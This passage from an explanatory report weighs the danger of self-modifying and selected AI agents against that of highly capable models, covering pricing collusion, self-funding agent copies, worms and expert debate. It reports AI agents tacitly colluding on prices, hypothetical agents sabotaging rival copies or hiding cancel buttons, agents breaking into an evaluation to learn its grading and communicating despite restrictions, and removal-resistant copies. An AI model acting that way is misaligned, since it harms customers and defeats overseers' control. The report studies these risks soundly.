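After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that was not used in the search. Inherited changes outside the weights tripled its SWE-bench score, from 19.0% with the first agent's program to 59.5% with the evolved one.

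Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents. They ran everything in isolated environments with time limits and kept the agents' full family tree for people to review. They warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify misaligned behaviour over generations. That risk follows directly from the Price equation, but their experiments don't measure it.

### Continual Harness

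The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent before it can have offspring. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes while it works. The harness is everything around the language model: its instructions, helper agents, skills and memory. In earlier experiments, people watched Google's Gemini models play Pokémon games and rewrote the harness when the models got stuck. Here, the language model rewrites the harness itself. At regular intervals, it checks its recent play for signs of failure, such as walking in circles, and then edits all four parts without restarting the game.

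The benefit of self-editing depended on the model. On Pokémon Emerald, the strongest Gemini model tested reached all the milestones at a typical cost of $130 with self-editing, compared with 98% of them at $215 without it. The weakest reached only 3% to 13% of the milestones with self-editing, compared with about 20% without it, so a weak system can get worse when it is free to rewrite itself.

An agent can get stuck by following a rule it wrote for itself, as one did in the earlier experiments. It wrote a new tool for choosing a destination from a menu, deleted an older tool, and added a note to its memory to trust the new one. It then called the new tool in the wrong format and got stuck for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours. If a script had copied the agent during that time, every copy would have inherited the note.

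Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness as a reason regulators urgently need to assess whether AI systems can evolve. Continual Harness does provide heritable variation, since a later run can start with the harness from an earlier one. In one version, training also updated the model's weights between stretches of play. But a single agent playing a single game doesn't compete with other agents, so this is mostly the inherited learning that Lo and Zhao call Lamarckian. Selection happens only among the parts of the harness, as when the model deletes helper agents that haven't proved useful. The marketing firm's Friday script would add competition between agents.

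Other developers have added some safeguards. *Prime Agent* (2026), which uses Continual Harness, carries notes over to later sessions only on explicit request, and keeps old versions so that someone can undo a change. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) evaluates each proposed change before adopting it, because new notes and tools can damage an agent's existing abilities.

### Where human choice thins out

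All of these are breeder settings, because people chose the goals and could stop the copying. Boudry relies on this control when he calls today's AI domesticated. But how much people choose varies widely. At OpenAI and Meta, staff approve each version, though they rely heavily on what users like. In El and Zou's experiments and the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the rule for picking winners and then let it run. In Continual Harness, the model selects which of its own notes to keep. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves.

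The table sets out what a test before deployment could have caught.

| System | Capability test | Test of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| El and Zou's models | Nothing relevant, since both models are weak | The rise in false claims, with enough messages to detect rare ones |
| GPT-4o update | Nothing relevant, since the fault was in its manner | Sycophancy, if OpenAI had measured it |
| Meta's characters | Weaker general abilities than the ordinary Llama model | Emoji use, and flattery or dependence if Meta had measured them |
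| Darwin Gödel Machine | The rise in coding ability, if testers ran the complete agent | Bad habits in a finished agent, if testers knew what to look for |
| Continual Harness | Ability at the start of the run | Behaviour at the start of the run |

For the first three systems, selection on each version ends before its release to the public. A developer can stop at that point and test it, so the main difficulty is knowing which behaviour to measure. The same is true of the Darwin Gödel Machine if people deploy only a finished agent. Continual Harness has no such stopping point. It starts a run with generic instructions, no memory and no skills of its own, and within a day it may have used skills it wrote itself hundreds of times. Testing it properly would mean retesting it as it changes, or limiting what it can change between tests.

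## What do markets do to populations of simple systems?

Pricing software also changes its behaviour after launch, partly in response to other companies' software. In January 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reported that the share of advertised pricing jobs in the US that involved AI had risen more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024. Most pricing programs are far too weak to cross a capability threshold. Economists have tested them in simulated markets and measured their effects in real ones, so the programs are useful evidence of what markets do to weak systems.

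### Learning to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two firms selling similar products. In every period, both firms set their prices at the same time, each using a program that ran Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error.

The program could choose between 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. It kept a table with an entry for every combination of remembered prices and next price, or 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Each entry was an estimate of the long-run profit from choosing that price in that situation. After each period, the program updated one entry:

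new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ (0.95 in the main experiments) sets how much future profit counts. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to the price with the highest estimate. Nobody programmed them to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

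Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale from 0%, the profit under ordinary competition, to 100%, the profit if one company owned all the firms. The programs' profits ended up between 70% and 90%. In a representative setting, the average was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To check whether prices were high simply because the programs had learned badly, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and both usually returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this response made the original cut unprofitable. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't respond to a cut, earned only modestly more than the competitive profit.

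None of this involves selection between systems, because each firm kept the same program throughout and no program inherited anything from another. Testing one program in isolation would also have missed the problem. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again as the programs adjusted to each other.

The experiment's main weakness is that the programs learned slowly. At a typical setting, they took 850,000 periods to settle, which is about eight years if they set a price every five minutes. Profits started to rise much earlier, but few firms would let a program set random prices for months while it learned.

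### Language models as price setters

Language models don't need that training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of each firm's price in a similar market for 300 periods. Each period, the model received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers told it to pursue long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

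Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other stated that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions, but they rose further with the first, and profits came close to a monopolist's. The main results also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

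The notes themselves affected prices. When Fish and colleagues rewound some runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the model set substantially higher prices. If avoiding price cuts raised earnings at the marketing firm, the Friday script could spread a similar note to every copy.

It is less clear how well collusion survives in messier markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers in a simulated market, mostly using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model.

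| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents, with 32 billion and 14 billion parameters | 21% |

Differences in goals or information weakened collusion, and a fifth seller nearly ended it. Making one of the models smaller hardly mattered. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, so a limit on one seller's capability would have done little for customers.

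*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets of four sellers using the cheapest model from each of four providers. Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, four copies of Gemini 72%, and four copies of DeepSeek's model 24%. Four copies of GPT captured none, because their prices drifted so high that too many customers stopped buying. These differences between models may partly explain why Keppo and colleagues, who used a DeepSeek model, found only weak collusion among four sellers. The number of sellers needed to protect customers probably depends on which model the sellers use.

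Selection for profit could undo collusion as well as spread it. When different models competed in Lee's mixed markets, DeepSeek's model earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini tended to open with the highest price, and its rivals took customers by charging a few cents less. If sellers kept switching to whichever model earned the most, DeepSeek's might take over, and the market would then capture only 24% of the collusive profit. This is speculative, because Lee didn't let sellers switch.

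### Petrol stations and online shops

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the software raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. Better demand forecasts would also have helped stations without rivals, so this pattern suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition.

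In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a shorter article by two of the same researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023) estimate that margins rose by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted the software than where none had. Stations in the markets with full adoption had also become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, much as Calvano and colleagues' programs did.

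The researchers had to infer which stations used the software, since stations don't disclose it. They looked for abrupt changes in four measures of pricing behaviour, including the number of price changes a day and the speed of response to competitors, and counted a station as an adopter if at least two changed within four weeks. They also couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same program.

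The evidence from online shops is more mixed. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports that sellers who adopted automatic repricing tools cut their prices by about 17%, and that market prices fell by about 10%. The tools' makers then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted one of these strategies, though they were still fairly rare. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, also report that programs that set both prices and advertising can settle on prices below the competitive level when searching takes shoppers a lot of effort.

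The resetting tools come closest to a market loop. People designed them, but sellers decide which ones to keep paying for. If sellers keep the tools that raise their profits, resetting will become more common even if no seller intends to raise prices across the market.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun*, regulators traced the crash to a program trying to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index within 20 minutes, without regard to price or time.

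Other programs then passed the contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The index fell another 1.7% in those few seconds. Orders to buy the futures had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

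Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later examined the transaction records and found that the high-frequency traders' programs followed the same trading pattern as prices fell as they had on the previous three days. Later research concluded that the programs hadn't caused the crash but had contributed to it.

Trading programs can produce a crash without changing, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose every 1% fall in price triggers enough automatic selling to push the price down by another 0.8%. An initial fall of 1% then grows to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5%. If each fall triggers another at least as large, prices keep falling until somebody steps in or the selling runs out. The same sum applies to a line of copies with a reproduction number of 0.8, although the trading programs don't copy themselves.

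Over months or years, trading firms keep the programs that make money, so selection may have helped to fill the market with fast ones. But there was no copying or inheritance that afternoon. A policy triggered only by selection pressure would therefore miss a crash like this, as well as the colluding pairs in Calvano and colleagues' study. To catch them, the policy would also have to consider how quickly systems act, how strongly they respond to one another, and whether somebody can halt them in time, as exchanges do with circuit breakers.

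### When can an agent pay for its own copies?

Income can also determine how many copies of an agent exist. An agent can keep running if it earns more than it costs to run, and it can multiply if the surplus pays for another copy. The population grows only if each copy pays for more than one new copy before it shuts down.

Suppose each copy of a sales agent earns $60 a month and spends $40 on computing and fees. Starting another copy costs $100, and a copy lasts four months on average before somebody closes its account. These figures are purely illustrative. If the copies pool their savings and spend everything on new copies, the reproduction number is

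R = lifetime × (income − running cost) / cost of a new copy = 4 × (60 − 40) / 100 = 0.8

The population shrinks even though every copy earns more than its running cost. For the population to hold steady, each copy must earn $65 a month, which covers its $40 running cost and a quarter of the $100 cost of replacing it.

| Change from the example | Reproduction number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | Shrinks |
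| Income rises to $70 | 1.2 | Grows |
| Running cost halves to $20 | 1.6 | Grows |
| Average lifetime doubles to eight months | 1.6 | Grows |
| Income falls to $35 | None | Copies can't cover their costs |

A fall in the price of computing could therefore turn a shrinking population into a growing one while the model stays exactly the same.

Growth also creates competition. If all the copies together can earn $13,000 a month, the population levels off at 200 copies, each earning $65. A variant that earns 10% more, or $71.50, has a reproduction number of 1.26. A 10% advantage in income becomes a 26% advantage in reproduction because only the surplus pays for new copies. Variant B at the marketing firm left 1.5 copies for every copy of A. In this crowded market, a variant could do the same with 19% more income. Selection can thus be strong even when the most profitable trick brings in only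 a little extra money.

The computing can be very cheap. Lee lists prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written for Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote about 112 tokens per pricing decision. If we guess that it also reads 800 tokens per decision, setting a price every hour costs about $1 a month, or about five cents with GPT-5 nano. For an agent with such a narrow job, finding customers is a much bigger obstacle than paying for the model.

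### Agents in business

In 2025, Anthropic's Project Vend had Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Keppo and colleagues cite the project as an early case of a language model setting real prices. The shop lost money over its first month or so, partly because Claude sold some goods below cost and gave discounts too readily. It did better in a second phase with newer models.

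In Vending-Bench, a simulation Andon Labs published in early 2025, models started with $500 and ran a vending machine with a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with about $2,200 on average, but in its worst run it ended below $500. Every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules.

These trials suggest that agents could sometimes cover small running costs, but not dependably. The trials are also old compared with current models. Neither allowed an agent to spend its profits on another copy of itself, so they tested whether agents could persist, not whether they could multiply. The 2026 pricing experiments are even weaker evidence about persistence, because Lee and Keppo and colleagues gave each agent a product and a supply of customers, and didn't deduct the cost of running the model from its profit.

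An agent that does everything for itself must win customers, keep accounts and avoid ruinous mistakes for months. Each of the marketing firm's agents only has to bring in enough money for the firm to keep paying for it, and a weak model can do that if it is good at one profitable task.

### Who decides which models survive?

Selection can also act on models that never handle money. Hammond and colleagues compare training by gradient descent to the development of a single organism. They compare the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to natural selection, because those choices influence which models people use, copy or ban.

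Selection pressure is different from competitive pressure, which can exist even when nothing adapts. For example, two fixed chatbots can compete for the same customers.

Hammond and colleagues worry most about contests in which one agent's loss is another's gain. Evolution plausibly favoured traits such as aggression, deception and spite in people, and similar contests might favour them in AI systems. The marketing firm runs such a contest because its Friday script ranks the copies against each other. An agent can survive by earning more or by making other copies earn less. Sending spam complaints about another copy's emails would help it survive, even though it would cost the firm money. If the script instead kept every copy that earned above a fixed amount, an agent would gain much less from sabotage.

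The same selection can have different effects on different models. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which language models played a game where everyone gains if all cooperate, but each player has an incentive not to. Later generations could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time across generations. GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini was often below 60%, even though the models had similar capabilities. The ranking from this 2024 experiment may not apply to current models, but the experiment shows that an assessor would have to test each model under the specific kind of selection involved.

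Hendrycks goes further and argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems in general. Whether it does depends partly on what the people choosing between systems reward.

### What buyers reward

Buyers often reward reliability. In a 2006 experiment, Paul Resnick and colleagues had an established eBay dealer sell matched sets of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more when they could see his good record. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to quickly drop pricing programs that perform badly. Firms would probably also drop a sales agent that loses orders or invents refunds.

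Safety can have commercial value too. Hammond and colleagues suggest that an AI system could commit to erasing private information, which a person can't reliably do, and that developers will have an incentive to build systems capable of such commitments. They also recommend identifiers for agents, so that customers can check an agent's record. Without identifiers, an agent with a bad reputation could return under another name, and a reward like the eBay dealer's 8% would give it little incentive to behave well.

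These rewards work best when the person choosing the system can see its faults and would suffer from them. Users may not notice flattery, and the person choosing pricing software often gains from the harm it does. A petrol station's owner may be happy with a program that reliably raises margins, while drivers pay more. Drivers can respond to one station's high prices by going to another, but that stops working once every station in town has the software.

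## Are weak systems under selection as dangerous as highly capable models?

Hendrycks doubts that buyers' good sense can withstand competition. He expects companies to give AI agents more work because agents cost less than people, and to stop checking that work after months without a mistake. Some companies will tell their agents not to break the law, while others will only tell them not to get caught. Agents under the looser rule have more options and so tend to earn more, and companies that insist on the stricter rule lose business. He argues that, over many generations, this favours agents that deceive people, gain power and resist shutdown.

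The argument rests on the premises that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become the main force shaping AI. "Selfish" here means spreading at the expense of others, with or without intent. A male lion that kills another male's cubs so that their mother will mate again sooner is selfish in this sense. Hendrycks also often calls an AI system selfish when it takes over somebody's job, which stretches the word a long way.

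Breaking rules pays only if the company seldom catches it. Suppose it gives an agent 5% more copies per generation, but the company finds and deletes a fraction d of the rule-breakers each time. The advantage disappears when

1.05 × (1 − d) = 1

so d is about 4.8%. A company that caught one rule-breaker in twenty would just about keep the behaviour from spreading. If the advantage were 50%, like that of variant B at the marketing firm, the company would have to catch one in three. Competition can therefore push either way, depending on how well somebody is watching.

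Hendrycks is mainly worried about highly capable systems, though. In his account, selection makes agents selfish, and he fears that humanity will catastrophically lose control if those agents also become more intelligent than people.

### Domesticated or feral?

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad conditions to show that AI will evolve, then predicts selfishness from what blind selection has produced in the wild. The traits a population evolves depend on who controls its reproduction and what they want. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, and it has produced many meek, obedient dogs because breeders killed the aggressive ones or kept them from mating.

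Boudry and Friederich don't think market competition changes this. Aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries, with help from regulation. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI has far more uses than a nuclear reactor, so regulators can't concentrate on a few well-understood failures. They also accept that engineers understand the inner workings of AI much less well than those of a reactor. The comparison with aviation and nuclear power works less well for pricing software, because its buyers don't bear the harm it does.

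Boudry accepts that AI bred to hold people's attention could harm society, as cigarettes do, but blames human profit-seeking rather than blind evolution. That explanation may be right, but it gives regulators little reassurance, since cigarettes kill millions of people a year. Boudry and Hendrycks disagree about whether AI will become selfish, but a safety policy has to deal with the harm either way.

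### Harm without intelligence

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI that evolves could be dangerous well before it reaches human-level ability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has five genes and no brain but changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread. *Robot Evolution* (2021) similarly argues that physical robots with an animal's intelligence might do serious harm if they were numerous and cooperated as ants or wasps do.

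Rabies is good evidence that manipulation takes no intelligence, but weaker evidence that manipulation without intelligence can be catastrophic. The virus kills tens of thousands of people a year, but it doesn't cause pandemics because people hardly ever pass it to one another.

The three authors also argue that AI systems and people need some of the same resources, so an efficient replicator will sooner or later take something we can't live without. This argument depends heavily on how long that would take. Copies need computing power and electricity, but even a botnet as large as Kimwolf has so little computing power that it would have to grow enormously before anyone ran short of either.

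Boudry answered the paper in a letter to the same journal in July. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close that is. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, and say these abilities would allow a move from breeder to ecosystem. Boudry answers that nobody has yet let such systems compete and reproduce in the wild.

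### Thousands of breeders

Even if an open-weight model never escapes, many people decide which versions of it to copy. The April paper argues that when users, hobbyists and competitors can all easily copy and modify a model, the result is more like an ecology than a farm. Boudry disagrees, pointing out that thousands of medieval farmers each chose their own seed and were still breeding crops. He adds that people's different tastes should make it less likely that one kind of AI takes over, just as breeders have produced many kinds of dog.

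He is right about traits on which tastes differ. Suppose a thousand firms each run a Friday script. If half of them like formal agents and half like chatty ones, neither style will take over everywhere. But if all thousand rank their agents by income, a trick that makes subscriptions hard to cancel can spread at every firm. Having many breeders doesn't prevent this when they all reward the same thing, which they may do without noticing, as when most raters slightly prefer flattery.

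Darwin described an intermediate case, "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by keeping the animals they like best, with no plan to alter it. This seems to fit many users of open-weight models better than either "breeder" or "ecosystem" does, because each user controls a few copies and nobody controls the population. Rana and Singh are right that the breeder-ecosystem distinction will be hard to apply until somebody works out how to measure it.

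### Does selecting for ability weaken control?

Farmers have mostly bred animals for traits that don't affect human control, such as milk yield or coat colour. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and the April paper warns that this closes "the very gap that enables human control". Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and that the programs now easily beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control.

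Chess is a convenient example because a chess program can act only on a board, whereas a sales agent with a payment account and an email address has more ways to evade its owner's control. OpenAI's decoy test is a better comparison, since Astra stayed within limits more reliably than the less capable Sol. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that capability and control can improve together if developers select for both.

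Greater ability still makes a lapse more harmful. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In other incidents, OpenAI agents under evaluation used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions. This was a population problem, but the agents were very capable and caused it without generations of selection.

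A clever enough agent might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich call this circular as an explanation of how selfishness evolves, because it assumes the agent is already selfish. The objection is fair, but selfishness could still come from another source, such as ordinary training. They also accept that AI deception could cause a catastrophe without natural selection.

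The worry that selection could make agents clever enough to escape control is only partly a worry about weak systems, because such agents would no longer be weak. Regular capability tests have a fair chance of catching that change, but they would be much less likely to catch deceit that spreads while ability stays constant.

Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that today's language models don't deceive in the biological sense. A moth doesn't know that the markings on its wings are deceptive, but genes for more effective markings leave more copies. A chatbot gets no similar benefit from making a false statement, because its future copies don't depend on whether anyone believes the statement. In his view, its apparent deception only imitates how people write.

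This is a good test, and the marketing firm's agents would meet it. An agent that hides the cancel button is copied more often, so its deceit evolves for the same reason the moth's wings did. Boudry's argument is reassuring about a chatbot whose honesty doesn't affect how often it is copied, but it gives some reason to worry about agents that are copied because they make sales.

### What outward tests miss

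Müller and colleagues argue that even human-controlled breeding of AI can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Rare failures are indeed hard to rule out by testing. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the model could still fail about once in every thousand tasks. Three million clean tests would lower that limit to about one in a million, but agents that handled ten million tasks a day could still fail about ten times a day.

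Boudry accepts that this is a risk, but notes that breeders judged dogs the same way for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. That precedent does not make the risk small, since he and Friederich also report that potato breeders often produced poisonous varieties when a dormant gene became active again. Developers have some advantages over those breeders, since OpenAI's newest monitoring can read a model's internal activity. But a software update can give every copy of a model the same fault overnight, whereas a poisonous potato spreads slowly.

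Rare failures matter far more in a strong model than in a weak one. If a model that can help make weapons fails once in a million conversations, one failure may be too many. A weak sales agent that fails once in a million tasks might promise a refund it can't give, and if it handles ten million tasks a day, a customer will probably complain within a week. Under selection, however, a rare fault can become common if it is profitable, and people may complain less about the most profitable faults.

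### What precaution can settle

The reply opens with the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues go further and think that, because some experts fear AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

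Boudry objects that the precautionary principle covers the risks of using a technology but not the harm of doing without it. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more clots. He is more sympathetic to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's narrower "anti-catastrophe principle", which covers only risks that are truly bad and irreversible.

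Under the Rio wording, measures must be cost-effective, so someone has to compare costs with benefits. Planning for the worst case avoids that comparison, but it can't rank the two dangers, because the worst case for highly capable models is just as bad as the worst case for weak systems under selection. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. A regulator with a limited budget would still have to decide which danger to examine first.

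The two sides also argued over whether AI is approaching a "Wuhan moment". The authors say they meant that scientists knew before COVID-19 the routes by which new animal diseases reach people, and that stricter rules could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anybody could have listed them all in advance, and expects troublesome feral AI to be just as hard to predict. If he's right, a list of dangerous capabilities drawn up beforehand will also have gaps.

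### The record of computer worms

Computer worms are our closest precedent for weak systems spreading by themselves. Boudry calls them a natural experiment that has run since the 1980s and now involves billions of machines. Worms haven't taken over the internet, and an industry works to contain them.

Computer worms have still done a lot of damage. In January 2003, the 376-byte Slammer worm infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. In May 2017, WannaCry disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England. Its spread slowed sharply after a researcher registered a web address he had found in its code. A month later, NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, by the US government's estimate.

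These programs had little or no intelligence, so even weak systems can cause billions of dollars in losses. But those losses are well below OpenAI's financial threshold for severe harm, since it would take about twenty attacks as costly as NotPetya to reach even $200 billion.

We can learn a good deal about weak replicators from forty years of worms, but rather little about what happens when weak replicators evolve, because people wrote both the worms and the improved versions. Boudry describes malware as constantly mutating, and some of it does rewrite its own code, but mainly to avoid detection by antivirus software, without changing what it does. He and Friederich were more accurate when they classed most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution because such viruses lack new variation.

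Heritable variation could make loose agents much harder to remove. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summary, any imperfect control will select for traits that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of an agent are loose, 1,000 of them resistant to the defenders' removal method, and both types double every three days if left alone. If the method removes half of the ordinary copies every day, almost none of those will be left after 30 days, but there will be about a million resistant copies.

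| Day | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 9,800 | 10,100 | 19,900 |
| 20 | 100 | 101,600 | 101,700 |
| 30 | 1 | 1,024,000 | 1,024,000 |

On day 10 the defenders have cut the population by 98% and might reasonably think they are winning. By day 30 the population is back above a million, and their method no longer works on it.

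Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins for good, as with malware. That is plausible, because defenders could find another method in ten days, and they will have capable AI of their own. But they would need to notice early that the remaining copies differ from the ones they removed. An ordinary worm is easier to handle, since its copies share the same weakness and one patch can protect against all of them.

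### The case for capability

A model that gives one user real help with a biological weapon could contribute to thousands of deaths without copying itself or evolving, and deleting the model afterward would not undo the harm. No weak system has shown similar potential.

Capability also makes most of the dangers of selection worse. Stronger agents can break into better-defended machines and write better notes for their successors. In Karten and colleagues' Pokémon experiments, the weakest Gemini model got worse when it could rewrite its own harness, so a population of weak agents may have mostly poor variants to select from. The most alarming forecasts about populations also assume strong models. Franzen reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months, though Franzen is more worried about people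 using AI to hurt each other.

Independent reviewers rely on capability too. Three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

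If the strongest models are safe because their abilities are limited, measuring ability is about the most useful thing a safety policy can do. A model with 8 billion parameters should be even safer for the same reason. But limited ability won't keep the strongest models safe for long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added that AI R&D capabilities were getting harder to measure.

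### Does "too weak" still hold for a million copies?

Running more copies of a weak model won't help much with harms that require a step no copy can manage, such as designing a new pathogen, but it can help when a step is merely unlikely to succeed. If each attempt has one chance in a million of succeeding, a million independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The real figure would probably be lower because copies of one model tend to fail in the same way, though agents that vary their notes and tools would fail in more varied ways.

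Other harms add up, such as small frauds by many copies of one sales agent. Limited capability offers little protection here, because each copy is already capable enough to commit a small fraud. The difficulty of finding so many victims without anyone noticing does protect people.

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August report covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It doesn't cover gradual change in a population of customers' agents, so METR's agreement in its October review isn't a finding that such populations are safe or that they are dangerous.

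METR has moved some way towards assessing more than one model at a time. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of rogue deployments among agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls regular assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than judging a single model at its public release. Such assessments could track how agents change from one assessment to the next, but they would not cover the marketing firm's thousand copies.

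### Comparing the two dangers

One copy of a highly capable model is far more dangerous than one weak system. A large population of weak systems might do as much harm through losses that accumulate, such as fraud, but is unlikely to match the capable model in causing sudden mass death. The table compares one capable model, misused or out of control, with a population of weak systems under selection.

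| | Highly capable model | Weak systems under selection | Evidence for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Possibly thousands of deaths from one misuse | Many small harms that could add up to billions of dollars | Capability tests for strong models; worms, which barely evolved, for weak ones |
| Speed | Potentially hours or days | Weeks or months for a trait to take over, if each generation lasts a week | Cyberattack tests; calculations and simulations |
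| Reversibility | Low after an attack or a theft of the weights | High while one company runs every copy, low once copies are on neglected devices | The GPT-4o rollback; botnets |
| Ease of detection | Fairly good before release, but getting worse | Poor in capability tests, better in records of what the copies do | METR's reviews; the GPT-4o update |

The reversibility row has good evidence for systems that a company controls. OpenAI could quickly withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, though it couldn't undo what the chatbot had already told people. Speed depends on the length of a generation. A firm that ran its script every hour would complete sixteen generations before staff returned the next morning.

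Severity is the hardest to compare. Experiments have shown that selection in training can make weak models less honest, and computer worms, which are weak programs, have done billions of dollars of damage. Nobody has yet observed self-copying AI agents becoming more harmful, or harder to remove, through selection outside human control, so on that question both sides rely on loose analogies with living things. Antibiotic resistance suggests that feral AI would be hard to eradicate. Boudry's observation that parasites almost never kill off their hosts suggests that feral AI wouldn't destroy us, but that is a low standard of safety, since COVID-19 killed millions of people without coming close to wiping us out.

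## How do other fields regulate replication, selection and feedback?

In other fields too, things that pass inspection one at a time can do harm once they spread or interact. Governments have rules for such cases in biology, medicine, finance and social media, and some of these rules have been in force long enough to show how well they work.

### Pathogen research

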